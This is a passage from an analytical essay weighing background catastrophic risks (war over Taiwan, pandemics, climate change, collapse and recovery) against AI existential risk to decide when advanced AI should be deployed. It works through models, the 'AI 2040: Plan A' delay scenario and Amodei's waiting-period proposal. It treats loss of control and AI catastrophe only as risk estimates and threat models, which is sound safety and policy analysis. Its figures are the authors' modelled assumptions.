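The last three factors, war, pandemic and depression, are the ones relevant to the pre-emption argument. Together they leave a 60% chance of avoiding derailment before 2043, which implies a derailment risk of about 2.6% a year. That is five times the combined rate of severe disruptions in the specialists' estimates, partly because of the deadline. A blockade that postponed transformative AGI from 2042 to 2046 would count as a derailment, although it would delay AI risk by only four years. If the deadline is 2100, a delay of several decades no longer matters, and only a lasting loss of the ability or the wish to build AGI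 counts. The chance of derailment by war, pandemic or depression then falls to 16%, or about 0.23% a year over 77 years. So on the same two people's numbers, the yearly risk of a disaster that stops AI is about a tenth of the risk of one that delays it.

Some critics objected that wars, depressions and pandemics cause one another, as the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War did, so treating them as separate factors counts the same risk more than once. The pair replied that the worst wars, pandemics and depressions of the past century looked fairly independent, and that each of their estimates assumed the other events had not happened. The dispute makes only a modest difference, because even if every derailing pandemic and depression coincided with a derailing war, the combined chance of derailment would fall only from 40% to 30%.

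A better objection is that the war factor assumes a world that has already expanded chip production enormously, and much of that production would probably be outside Taiwan. The pair called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

Their model also leaves out events that speed AI up. A severe war, or the fear of one, could set off a government race like the one for the atomic bomb. An expensive early superintelligence could supply the missing breakthroughs, or an economic boom could bring much more money into the field. If each of these three had a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. With 1% each, it would be about 3%. The pair agreed that they had given these scenarios no explicit probability, that including them was reasonable, and that doing so would produce much higher numbers.

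Since 2023, AI progress has made several of the technical steps outdated, at least for work done on a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn quickly enough, because people learn many skills through years of practice and feedback. Yet companies now sell models that complete software tasks lasting hours without having spent years practicing. For the cost step, they estimated the human brain's computing power and judged that chips at the time were about five orders of magnitude short of matching it for the same money and energy. But today's models do expert programming on ordinary data-center chips, so the brain was a poor guide to the cost of this kind of work. They also thought it unlikely that early AI would greatly accelerate AI research, but METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that it already has.

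Robots and a vast expansion of chip and power production are still ahead, but AI does not need them to do advanced cognitive work. Some forms of AI risk don't require them either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which a superintelligence causes harm through a single extraordinary act, such as releasing a designed virus, because running costs and mass deployment would not matter in those cases.

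The derailment factors need adjusting if transformative AGI arrives earlier. The pair advised readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce these factors substantially. At the annual rate their estimates imply, the chance of a derailing event is 2.5% over one year and 16% over seven.

### War and the supply of chips

A war over Taiwan is the event most likely to interrupt AI development. The nuclear specialists put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 25%, or nearly 5% a year. An invasion might cut off most of the world's best chips while killing far less than 1% of humanity, so it need not be a global catastrophe.

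Taiwan matters because of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the AI chips that Nvidia and others design. The latest comparison of its factories is in the Taiwanese outlet SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), which relays a December *New York Times* report. Handel Jones, who heads the research firm International Business Strategies, told the newspaper that TSMC's Arizona plant can produce about 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month. Taiwan produces 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, using processes about two generations ahead. Jones put Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10–12%, and those chips still go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that makes them ready to install.

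TSMC is trying to spread its production beyond Taiwan. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the company added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the potential total to $365 billion. A second factory there should open by the third quarter of 2027. According to SETN, Taiwan should have moved on to a newer process by then, so Arizona will still be about two generations behind. Taiwanese rules require overseas plants to stay at least one generation behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, doubts that American factories can make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because labor and water are short. The dependence on Taiwan also goes beyond TSMC, since Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners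 there.

An invader could not simply seize the factories and keep them running. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the plants need constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that Taiwanese staff might sabotage the machines or refuse to work, and that foreign toolmakers could disable the machines remotely. Production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's own plants elsewhere, but those factories have no spare capacity, and adapting a chip design to a different factory takes years.

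All this would cut off the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. If, for illustration, the world's stock of AI chips was about to double in a year and a war removed 90% of the new supply, the stock would grow by only 10% that year and, with the same supply each year, would take ten years to double. That would greatly delay a project that needs ten times today's computing power. It would barely affect a project that can succeed with the chips already in data centers, because researchers could keep improving the algorithms. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a war over Taiwan in 2029 would come too late to prevent advanced AI.

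A halt in the United States would also not stop AI development everywhere. Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. The Council on Foreign Relations takes this as a sign that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan. Chinese laboratories are probably only months behind American ones. Unless the war also wrecked Chinese factories and power stations, it could leave China in the lead and both governments more determined to win the AI race.

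A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would leave private investors with much less to spend on data centers. Bloomberg's economists estimate that it would shrink the world economy by more than 8% and cost the European Union about $2 trillion in the first year, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Governments might replace the lost investment, since countries at war have often paid for weapons research whatever the state of their economies, but they might also take the chips for other military uses.

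A nuclear war between great powers could do much more lasting damage, because it could destroy laboratories, data centers and power grids at the same time. Many of the leading researchers live around San Francisco and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that losing thousands of them would plausibly set AI back by years. The loss would matter less once AI systems do most of the research. Some of the equipment that chip factories need comes from specialists at a single site, so a few missiles could stop production on several continents. If soot then ruined harvests, survivors would use their labor and fuel to get food. Even so, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30% chance that a great-power nuclear war would not delay transformative AGI beyond 2043.

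### Pandemics and climate change

A pandemic can kill the people who run AI hardware or keep them from working, but it doesn't damage the hardware. COVID-19 killed millions and disrupted chip supplies for years, but AI research continued. OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a few months into the pandemic, and DeepMind's AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting protein shapes later that year. Programmers can work from home, and the data centers they use need few staff on site.

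Chip factories and power stations are more exposed, because their operators have to work on site. A disease that killed 1% of humanity would kill 1% of chip engineers if it struck every group equally, but fear might keep far more of them at home. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list lockdowns, closed borders and staff shortages among the likely causes of delay, along with a recession that would discourage investment in new factories. Most of these effects would pass within a few years, once people had vaccines or immunity.

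An engineered pathogen could be worse than a natural one. An attacker who released several at once, or a new one each year, could keep essential workers at home until electricity and food supplies failed. That is the most plausible way for a disease to stop AI development for decades, but it would take unusual skill and persistence. In a less severe outbreak, governments that wanted vaccines faster or companies that had lost workers might invest more in AI.

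Climate change is too slow to stop AI development on any of the timelines above. At the recent pace of about 0.25 °C per decade, the world would warm by about another 0.6 °C by 2050, the median date in the expert survey. Storms, heat and drought would temporarily close some factories and data centers, but companies could build new ones elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not include a separate factor for climate change, even in their estimate for 2100.

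Most of the worst climate outcomes would come late in the century, so they could pre-empt advanced AI only if it took that long to develop. The median expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100. Climate change could still affect AI indirectly before then, for instance if a failed harvest led to a war, or if governments limited the electricity that data centers may use. But such a limit would slow AI through regulation, and governments could lift it as easily as they imposed it.

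### Recovery after a catastrophe

Most global catastrophes would leave survivors who could eventually resume AI development. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' forecasts for nuclear weapons and pathogens imply that about one global catastrophe in nine would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply about one in sixty. The rest would destroy only some of what AI development needs, and how much survives depends mainly on how long industry is down.

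| | After a few years of disruption | After decades of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Damaged or idle | Gone, with most of the skill to run them |
| Existing AI chips | Mostly usable | Mostly broken or without power |
| Model weights and training data | Intact in many places | Unreadable unless somebody kept copying them |
| Papers and textbooks | Intact | Partly intact, mainly in print |
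| Safety researchers | Fewer and scattered | Dead or long retired |
| International agreements | Weakened or suspended | Gone |

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are the hardest of these to destroy in a short disaster. Companies in the United States and China have published the weights of many capable models, and people around the world have downloaded them. A war that destroyed every major laboratory would still leave working AI systems on thousands of machines. Surviving programmers could use those systems to resume work close to where the field had stopped.

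Population growth gives one rough estimate of how long recovery from a longer collapse would take. At 1% a year, humanity would replace a 10% loss in about 11 years, a 50% loss in about 70 and a 90% loss in about 230. The chip industry might take longer to recover than the population, because it depends on thousands of specialized suppliers and on customers rich enough to buy its chips. It could also recover faster, since survivors would have books, samples and the knowledge that such technology is possible.

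West Germany and Japan rebuilt their bombed-out economies within about a decade of the Second World War, which gives some reason to expect recovery after a disaster. But both had help from the United States, which the war had hardly damaged, and a worldwide disaster might leave no rich country able to help. People have also burned much of the most accessible coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution would have to start with poorer deposits, or with wood, water power and scavenged solar panels. Nobody has observed a modern industrial society rebuild without outside help, so any precise probability of recovery is a guess.

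### A second approach to advanced AI

If industry recovers, people will probably approach advanced AI again, and the pre-emption argument then depends on whether they do it more safely.

If a catastrophe interrupted AI development, survivors might handle it more safely when it resumed. Survivors of a catastrophe caused by technology might be more willing to restrain technology, much as governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. Theorists would have extra decades to work on the problem, if anyone could afford to pay them. Chips would be scarce for a long time, making it harder for a reckless project to gather enough in secret. People would also have a record of how the first AI systems behaved and where they went wrong.

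The opposing argument is that societies would be less careful with AI after a great war. Safety researchers, outside evaluators and treaties need money and trust, and both would be scarce. The surviving states might be enemies with little left to lose, or dictatorships that had kept order by force. A poor country that saw AI as its way out of misery would have a strong motive to skip safety tests.

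If knowledge of how to build AI survived a catastrophe, it could add to the danger. So far, chips and algorithms have improved together, and each new model has given researchers some experience before the next one arrived. Developers rebuilding after a catastrophe could already have the old papers and weights when chip factories reopened. They might then go through stages in a few years that originally took decades, with less time to notice problems.

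Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how long the interruption lasts. A delay of three or four years that leaves two hostile powers with their model weights and data centers looks worse than no delay. After a century's delay, society would be so different that any argument about how cautious it would be is close to guesswork.

The total effect on AI risk can still be bounded. Let a be the risk from a first approach, b the risk from a second one, and r the chance that humanity recovers far enough to make it. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is

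(1 − q)a + qrb.

Suppose a is Ord's 20%, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 5.8%, and the chance of recovery is 90%. Total AI risk is then 19.9% if the second approach is as dangerous as the first, 19.4% if it is half as dangerous, and 20.9% if it is twice as dangerous. With these numbers, an interruption raises total AI risk, contrary to the pre-emption argument, whenever b is above about 22%, which is only slightly higher than a.

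Some of today's safety work would also still be useful after such a disaster. Techniques for monitoring a particular model would be of little use fifty years later, but a general result about how training shapes an AI system's goals would still be useful if a copy survived. It might even be more valuable then than now, because very few people might be left who could rediscover it.

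## When background risk justifies building advanced AI sooner

If waiting does little to make AI safer, a background risk could be a reason to build advanced AI sooner, even if that risk is far too small to make AI safety work pointless.

### The order of arrival

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology. A superintelligence that worked as intended could deflect asteroids, help contain pandemics and keep people from misusing later inventions. Nanotechnology or synthetic biology would do much less to make a superintelligence safe. Humanity may therefore have to survive only one dangerous transition if superintelligence comes first, rather than all of them if it comes last.

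Suppose a new biological technology has a 5% chance of ending humanity if people face it without AI's help, and AI has a 20% chance, as in Ord's estimate. If AI comes first and removes the biological danger, the chance of surviving both is 80%. If the biological technology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. To make up the difference, the extra time would have to lower AI risk by about a fifth, from 20% to about 15.8%. So in this example AI should come first unless the delay would reduce its risk by at least that much.

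The argument for building AI before other dangerous technologies applies only to technologies that don't exist yet. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and the climate is already warming, so building AI earlier could at most shorten humanity's exposure to them. The argument also gives no reason to hurry if AI will come first anyway. In *Differential Technological Development* (2015), Open Philanthropy gives the example of advanced AI due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology, due in 2060. Building the AI a few years earlier would not change the risk from the nanotechnology.

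*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that these future technologies are the strongest reason to build advanced AI sooner, because the older dangers are too small to justify it. The paper assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by one percentage point. On Ord's figures, each year of delay adds about 0.001 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, the same from climate change, 0.0001 from all natural dangers together, and about 0.03 from engineered pandemics.

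The comparison's assumption that AI risk falls by a steady one point a year is weak. Cutting the risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, since researchers will tend to fix the easy problems first. As AI becomes safer, each extra year of research removes less risk, and at some point the background hazard for that year could be larger than the reduction.

### Open Philanthropy's estimate

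Open Philanthropy compared the two effects using figures from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, with five percentage points of that from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. It assumed that safe advanced AI would end all these other risks, so building it five years sooner would reduce extinction risk by 0.82 points. AI risk would have to rise from 5% to more than 5.82% to outweigh that reduction.

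Whether AI risk would rise that much depends on what researchers would have achieved in the lost years. Suppose twenty more years of safety research would halve AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year then adds an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk but removes 0.165 points of background risk, so building AI sooner slightly lowers the total. Open Philanthropy called the overall effect unclear. It had little confidence in the conference's numbers and guessed that the participants were unusually worried about catastrophes.

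Later estimates reverse the result. The experts' extinction forecasts for nuclear weapons and pathogens in the 2022 tournament add up to about 0.02 percentage points a year, so losing a year of safety research would add about six times as much risk as it avoids. On Ord's figures, all dangers other than AI add up to roughly 0.07 points a year. Halving his 10% risk from AI over twenty years would reduce risk by 0.25 points a year, more than three times as much. The 2015 calculation favored building AI sooner because people at the conference put the chance of extinction from other causes at 14%.

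Open Philanthropy also pointed out that the risks from future technologies are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. They may be small now, grow as the technologies mature, and shrink again once people have defenses. An average over 85 years is then a poor guide to the danger of waiting in any particular year.

### A formula for the best date

A simple model gives the best date to deploy advanced AI when its risk falls by a constant percentage each year, which allows for diminishing returns. The symbol q, which stood for the chance of pre-emption in the previous section, stands here for AI risk. The model has four assumptions:

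1. Each year brings a constant hazard d of a background catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects.
2. People can deploy advanced AI in any year T they choose. With probability q(T) it causes an existential catastrophe, and otherwise it removes all further danger.
3. Until then, safety research lowers q at a rate of k a year.
4. The only goal is to maximize the chance that humanity ends up safe.

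Humanity ends up safe if it survives until year T and the AI then works as intended. The chance of both is

P(T) = exp(−dT) × (1 − q(T)).

Now suppose people wait a little longer, by a small fraction of a year Δ. The background hazard lowers P by a proportion dΔ. Meanwhile q falls by kqΔ, so the chance that the AI works rises from 1 − q to 1 − q + kqΔ, a proportional gain of kqΔ/(1 − q). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss:

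kq/(1 − q) > d.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − q and collecting the terms in q gives

q > d/(d + k).

The best policy is therefore to wait until AI risk has fallen to d/(d + k) and then deploy. From a starting risk q₀, risk after T years is q₀ exp(−kT), so the wait lasts

T = ln(q₀(d + k)/d) / k.

The table assumes that AI deployed today would have a 10% risk and that k is 10% a year, so the risk would fall to about 9% after one year.

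| Background hazard d, per year | AI risk worth accepting | Best wait | Chance of ending up safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 46 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 23 years | 96.7% |
| 1% | 9% | 1 year | 90.05% |

Immediate deployment would give a 90% chance in every row. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, deploying immediately lowers the chance by almost seven percentage points compared with waiting. At 1% a year, waiting gains almost nothing, and waiting 23 years would be much worse than deploying at once.

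The best wait depends on k, the yearly rate at which safety research reduces AI risk, which nobody has measured. If d, the background risk, is 0.1% a year, a k of 50% shortens the best wait to 8 years because researchers make AI very safe very quickly. A k of 3% lengthens it to 38 years. But at 1% the best wait falls to 10 years, and below about 0.9% there is no reason to wait, because each year of delay adds more background risk than it removes in AI risk. The case for building advanced AI immediately is therefore strongest if safety research is expected to progress very slowly.

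### Which hazards to count

Only existential catastrophes belong in d, and only those that advanced AI would have prevented. A danger that would be just as large afterwards gives no reason to deploy sooner. (Ordinary deaths from age and disease don't end humanity's prospects, so they don't belong in d either, although Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts them because he considers only the interests of people alive today.)

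Counting nuclear wars from which humanity would recover makes d far too large. The table shows the effect, using the specialists' estimates for nuclear weapons and again a k of 10%.

| Event | Hazard per year | AI risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 0.11% | 1.1% |
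| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.007% | 0.07% |

Someone using the first figure would accept about 260 times as much AI risk as someone using the last. The last figure is probably a little too low, because a nuclear war could also leave survivors who never rebuild. But even if that outcome were four times as likely as extinction, the total hazard would be 0.035% a year, and the acceptable AI risk would be about a third of 1%.

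A war that kills a billion people is a reason to act even if humanity recovers. One way to include such catastrophes in d is to give them partial weight. If a global catastrophe is a tenth as bad as an existential one, the experts' estimate of a 0.16% annual risk from nuclear weapons and pathogens adds 0.016 percentage points to d, roughly doubling the figure for extinction alone. The same weight should then apply to smaller disasters that AI might cause, which the 2026 panel of AI experts thought quite likely.

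Reasonable values of d run from about 0.02% a year, based on the tournament experts' extinction figures, to 0.07%, based on Ord's. With a k of 10% and a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is between 34 and 46 years. If the true values of d are ten times higher, the best wait is between 11 and 23 years. A much lower k would change these results, but a small drop in AI risk is enough to justify waiting one year. If d is 0.07% a year, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk from 20% to 19.94%.

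A rising hazard changes the answer more than a high one that stays constant. Suppose d is 0.02% now but doubles every ten years, as more people learn to engineer pathogens. It would pass 0.1% after 23 years, and the best wait would fall from 46 years to 27. The rule for any given year is the same as before, so a danger that will be serious in 2050 is a reason to be ready to deploy AI by the 2050s, but not to deploy it in 2028.

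### Governments under threat

A government may care more about its own country's survival than about humanity's. Nuclear war could destroy one country and leave most of the world alive, so the government's d is higher than humanity's. If its d is 1% a year and k is 10%, it will accept an AI risk of up to 9%. With humanity's d of 0.02% and the same k, the acceptable risk is only 0.2%. If the AI risk is between 0.2% and 9%, a government that correctly judges its own interests will deploy AI that is too dangerous for everybody else.

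Rivalry widens the gap. If the government also sees a 4% chance each year that an enemy will deploy advanced AI first, and considers that as bad as destruction, its d is 5% and it will accept a 33% risk. Humanity as a whole loses much less if one country overtakes another, at least if the winner's AI works. The other government can make the same calculation, and when either one hurries, the other sees a greater risk of falling behind.

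Better safety techniques could in theory make a government threatened by war more likely to deploy advanced AI too soon. Suppose AI risk is 12%, which is too high for that government, and researchers publish a method that lowers it to 8%. The government then deploys immediately, although humanity would have gained from a longer wait. But without the method, it would have deployed about three years later anyway, when the risk had fallen to 9%. Publishing does harm only if something else would have happened in those three years, such as a treaty or a change of government. That seems a weak reason to keep safety research secret, but it is a better reason to reduce the threat of war, because a government that feels safe can wait.

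### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The two governments would locate nearly all AI chips, move them into data centers that both sides can inspect, and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s they would pause for several years once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI for safety research.

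A fixed delay needs a slightly different formula. Let q₀ be the AI risk in 2030 and q₁ the risk in 2040. The delay pays if

q₀ > 1 − exp(−10d) × (1 − q₁).

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow it. If q₁ is 15%, the delay lowers overall risk when the AI risk in 2030 would be above 16% at a background hazard of 0.1% a year, or above 23% at 1% a year. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, a probability far above both thresholds. If the 2030 risk is Ord's 20%, the delay still lowers overall risk unless the background hazard exceeds 0.6% a year.

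Somebody more optimistic about AI might put its risk at 10% without a ten-year delay and 3% with it. The delay would be worthwhile if the background risk were 0.1% a year, because the AI risk without a delay would only have to exceed 4%. At a background risk of 1% a year, it would have to exceed 12%, so the delay would not be worthwhile. Nuclear war and pandemics are therefore a reason to reject the delay only for someone who thinks the risk from AI is fairly low and the risk from other catastrophes is very high.

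The delay could be longer than ten years. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so superintelligence might arrive well before 2030 if nobody slows it down. If we count the delay from 2027, the thresholds for a 15% risk in 2040 rise only slightly, to 16% and 25%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why the plan doesn't delay longer. His main worry is that the agreement would collapse, as arms control treaties have. He also worries that a government could train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, perhaps 1.5% of its total, and that better algorithms would eventually let small groups do the same on ordinary hardware. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar dangers come last in his list. He expects the falling risk from AI and the rising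 cumulative risk from these other dangers to "meet in the middle" after decades, not centuries.

The decision to keep waiting should depend on how much background risk another year would add and how much AI risk it would remove, since the background risk already run can't be undone. If background risk (d) is 0.1% a year, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year (k), the accumulated background risk and the remaining AI risk are equal after about 17 years, when both are 1.7%. But AI risk is still falling faster than background risk is accumulating, so the best date to build advanced AI is 23 years from the start.

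Alexander is probably right to put a collapse of the agreement first among the dangers of delay. Suppose the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse leads to a race with a 50% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%. The possibility of collapse then adds 1.75 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe each year, while a background hazard of 0.1% a year adds less than a tenth of a point. These numbers are invented, but the agreement would have to be far more stable than most arms treaties before nuclear war or pandemics became the main danger of delay. Those who proposed the plan gave something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

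The plan would also bring many of the benefits of advanced AI before 2040. Expert-level systems could design vaccines and monitor for new diseases in the mid-2030s, several years before superintelligence. If those systems halved the background hazard from 2035 on, the ten-year delay would carry as much background risk as seven and a half years at the full rate. The systems might also create hazards of their own.

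In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter suggested aiming for a longer delay, of more than 25 years. Another objected that even if governments strictly control large data centers, researchers who remain free to publish will probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but he called a stricter plan a serious proposal that might be better.

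### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants a law that limits how fast AI can improve its own successors. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

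The wait would delay advanced AI only modestly, because companies could keep doing research with their previous best model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, the 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version Anthropic has committed to postponed it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 3.5 to 5 months to the time until AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

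Background risk is not a serious objection to a delay of 126 days. If AI risk is 20% and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the delay reduces total risk as long as it lowers AI risk below 19.97%. If the hazard is 1% a year, the delay has to lower AI risk below 19.7%. A few useful results in safety research could plausibly lower it that much.

It is less clear that four months is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock object that his proposals would not produce a delay that long. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short to make the risk very small, and that a delay of many years would probably need an agreement with China.

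Amodei's optimism about a short delay is also a reason to consider a longer one. Suppose two extra years would halve AI risk, so that k is about 35% a year. With a starting AI risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about twelve years. The risk from nuclear war and pandemics is too small to justify waiting only two years, so Amodei would need another reason, such as a rival who will not wait or safety researchers soon running out of useful work.

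### Does waiting make AI safer?

Most disagreements about AI risk seem to concern what will happen, not what people value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and compared opposing arguments in pairs. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. The acceleration argument fits this pattern, since people on both sides want humanity to survive but disagree about what a delay would do.

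Two of the podcast's guests differ widely in those expectations. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If Yampolskiy is right, AI risk stays close to 100% and k is close to zero.

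With a k of zero, the formula favors immediate deployment at any level of AI risk, even 99%, because in the formula a constant background hazard eventually destroys humanity unless AI prevents it. Yet at a hazard of 0.02% a year, humanity would survive for another 5,000 years on average. The formula gives those years no value and leaves out every other way people might make themselves safe. Deploying a superintelligence with a 99% risk is a terrible choice if humanity has even a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety without it. The model is useful for choosing a deployment date when AI risk is low or falling, but not for deciding whether to build something that will probably kill everyone.

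Waiting could also make AI more dangerous. If companies stopped research but kept making chips, a later project would have far more computing power from the start. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom worried in *Superintelligence* that more hardware would let people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and would give small projects, which may be less careful, a better chance. This is why *Plan A* provides for destroying chips made after the agreement if the agreement fails.

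The value of a year of delay also depends on when it comes. Researchers who don't know what advanced AI will look like may spend years on techniques that won't apply to it. They can run experiments on the real problems once they have a system close to the final one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next will be safe, and that AI systems can do much of this research. A year of delay in 2027 may therefore be worth several in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's figure of twenty years to halve the risk could be too high for the years just before superintelligence.

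Some AI risk may remain however long people wait, for instance because a government could misuse even a system that works perfectly. Suppose research can never bring the risk below 5%. With a starting risk of 20%, a k of 10% on the part that research can remove, and a background hazard of 0.1%, people should accept a risk of 6% instead of 1%. But the best wait only falls from 30 years to 28, because the removable part of the risk is still worth removing.

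### Whether AI would remove the other dangers

Advanced AI could reduce some dangers much more than others. Open Philanthropy thought biological weapons might become a far smaller threat, while nuclear weapons could remain very destructive. AI could help detect a new pathogen and design a vaccine against it. But it can take away a government's missiles only with the government's consent or by force, and an AI that disarms governments by force is close to what people fear from AI.

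In *Plan A*, the United States and China agree around 2040 to give their AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, once they are confident that the systems are safe. An AI could then refuse an order to launch. Alexander presents this as the way to end the risks of moving slowly. But in this scenario a political decision ends the nuclear danger, and governments willing to make that decision could probably also reduce their arsenals without waiting for superintelligence.

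If AI removed 90% of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens and 30% of that from nuclear weapons, the tournament experts' figures would give a d of about 0.01% a year. With a k of 10%, that justifies an AI risk of only 0.1%. The 2026 panel's forecasts offer little support for a larger effect, since they imply about the same background risk whether AI progress is fast or slow.

People can also lower the hazards directly. Nuclear specialists expected six policies to halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and none of them involves deploying a superintelligence. Suppose similar measures halved the whole background hazard, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. In the model with a starting AI risk of 10%, the chance of ending up safe would rise from 96.7% to 98%, and the best wait would lengthen from 23 years to 30. Direct measures therefore save lives now and give safety researchers more time, while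 deploying AI earlier reduces the same hazards only by adding AI risk.

### The silence of the universe

Known dangers may be only part of the background risk. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei argued that Bostrom was wrong to treat the risks of a world without AI as low. Her argument starts from the great filter, a proposed explanation for why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations. If even a tiny fraction of the about 10²² stars within view had produced a civilization that spread across space, people would probably have noticed. So at least one step between a new star and such a civilization must be extremely hard.

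The hard step may be behind humanity, perhaps because life almost never begins. It may also lie ahead, in which case humanity will probably fail at it as others have. On one way of reasoning about our own existence, the second possibility is more likely, because many more civilizations reach our stage if the early steps are easy, and we are more likely to find ourselves in a universe with many such civilizations.

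Kenzi Amodei then argued that the filter is probably not AI of the kind Bostrom feared. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then used the resources of other stars would be as visible as its makers would have been. So if the filter lies ahead, it probably comes before AI. The known dangers don't look deadly enough to be the filter, which leaves dangers nobody has thought of, and those would make d much higher than any forecaster's estimate.

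Readers of the notes raised two good objections. An AI could destroy a civilization and then not spread through space, so AI could still be the filter. And if no known danger comes close to stopping every civilization, that is some evidence that we have already passed the hard step.

Even if Kenzi Amodei is right about the filter, humanity doesn't necessarily need to hurry. A filter that explains the silence must stop nearly every civilization, including those that built AI as fast as they could. A 10% chance of facing one therefore makes humanity's prospects about 10% worse whenever it builds AI, and the choice of date still depends on the 90% chance that there is no filter. Speed would help much more against an unknown danger of moderate size, say 1% a year. But the silence is not evidence of such a danger, because 37% of civilizations would survive a century of it, too many to leave the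 sky empty.

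## Counting ordinary deaths as a cost of delay

Nuclear war and pandemics may be too unlikely to justify building advanced AI quickly, but ordinary death is certain. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from aging and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of them from dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts these deaths as a cost of delay and asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive.

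The paper takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist later, so it treats extinction as the loss of every future generation. Bostrom compares people today to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the patient will soon die of the disease without it.

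Counting ordinary deaths makes the background hazard far larger. The average person has about 40 years left, so Bostrom sets the yearly risk of death at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. That is more than a hundred times the tournament experts' estimate of 0.02% for extinction from nuclear weapons and pathogens. Even if every global catastrophe from those two sources killed everyone, the yearly risk of death would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.7%. On this view, the case for speed is almost entirely about old age and disease, and would be nearly as strong without nuclear weapons.

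### Launching now or never

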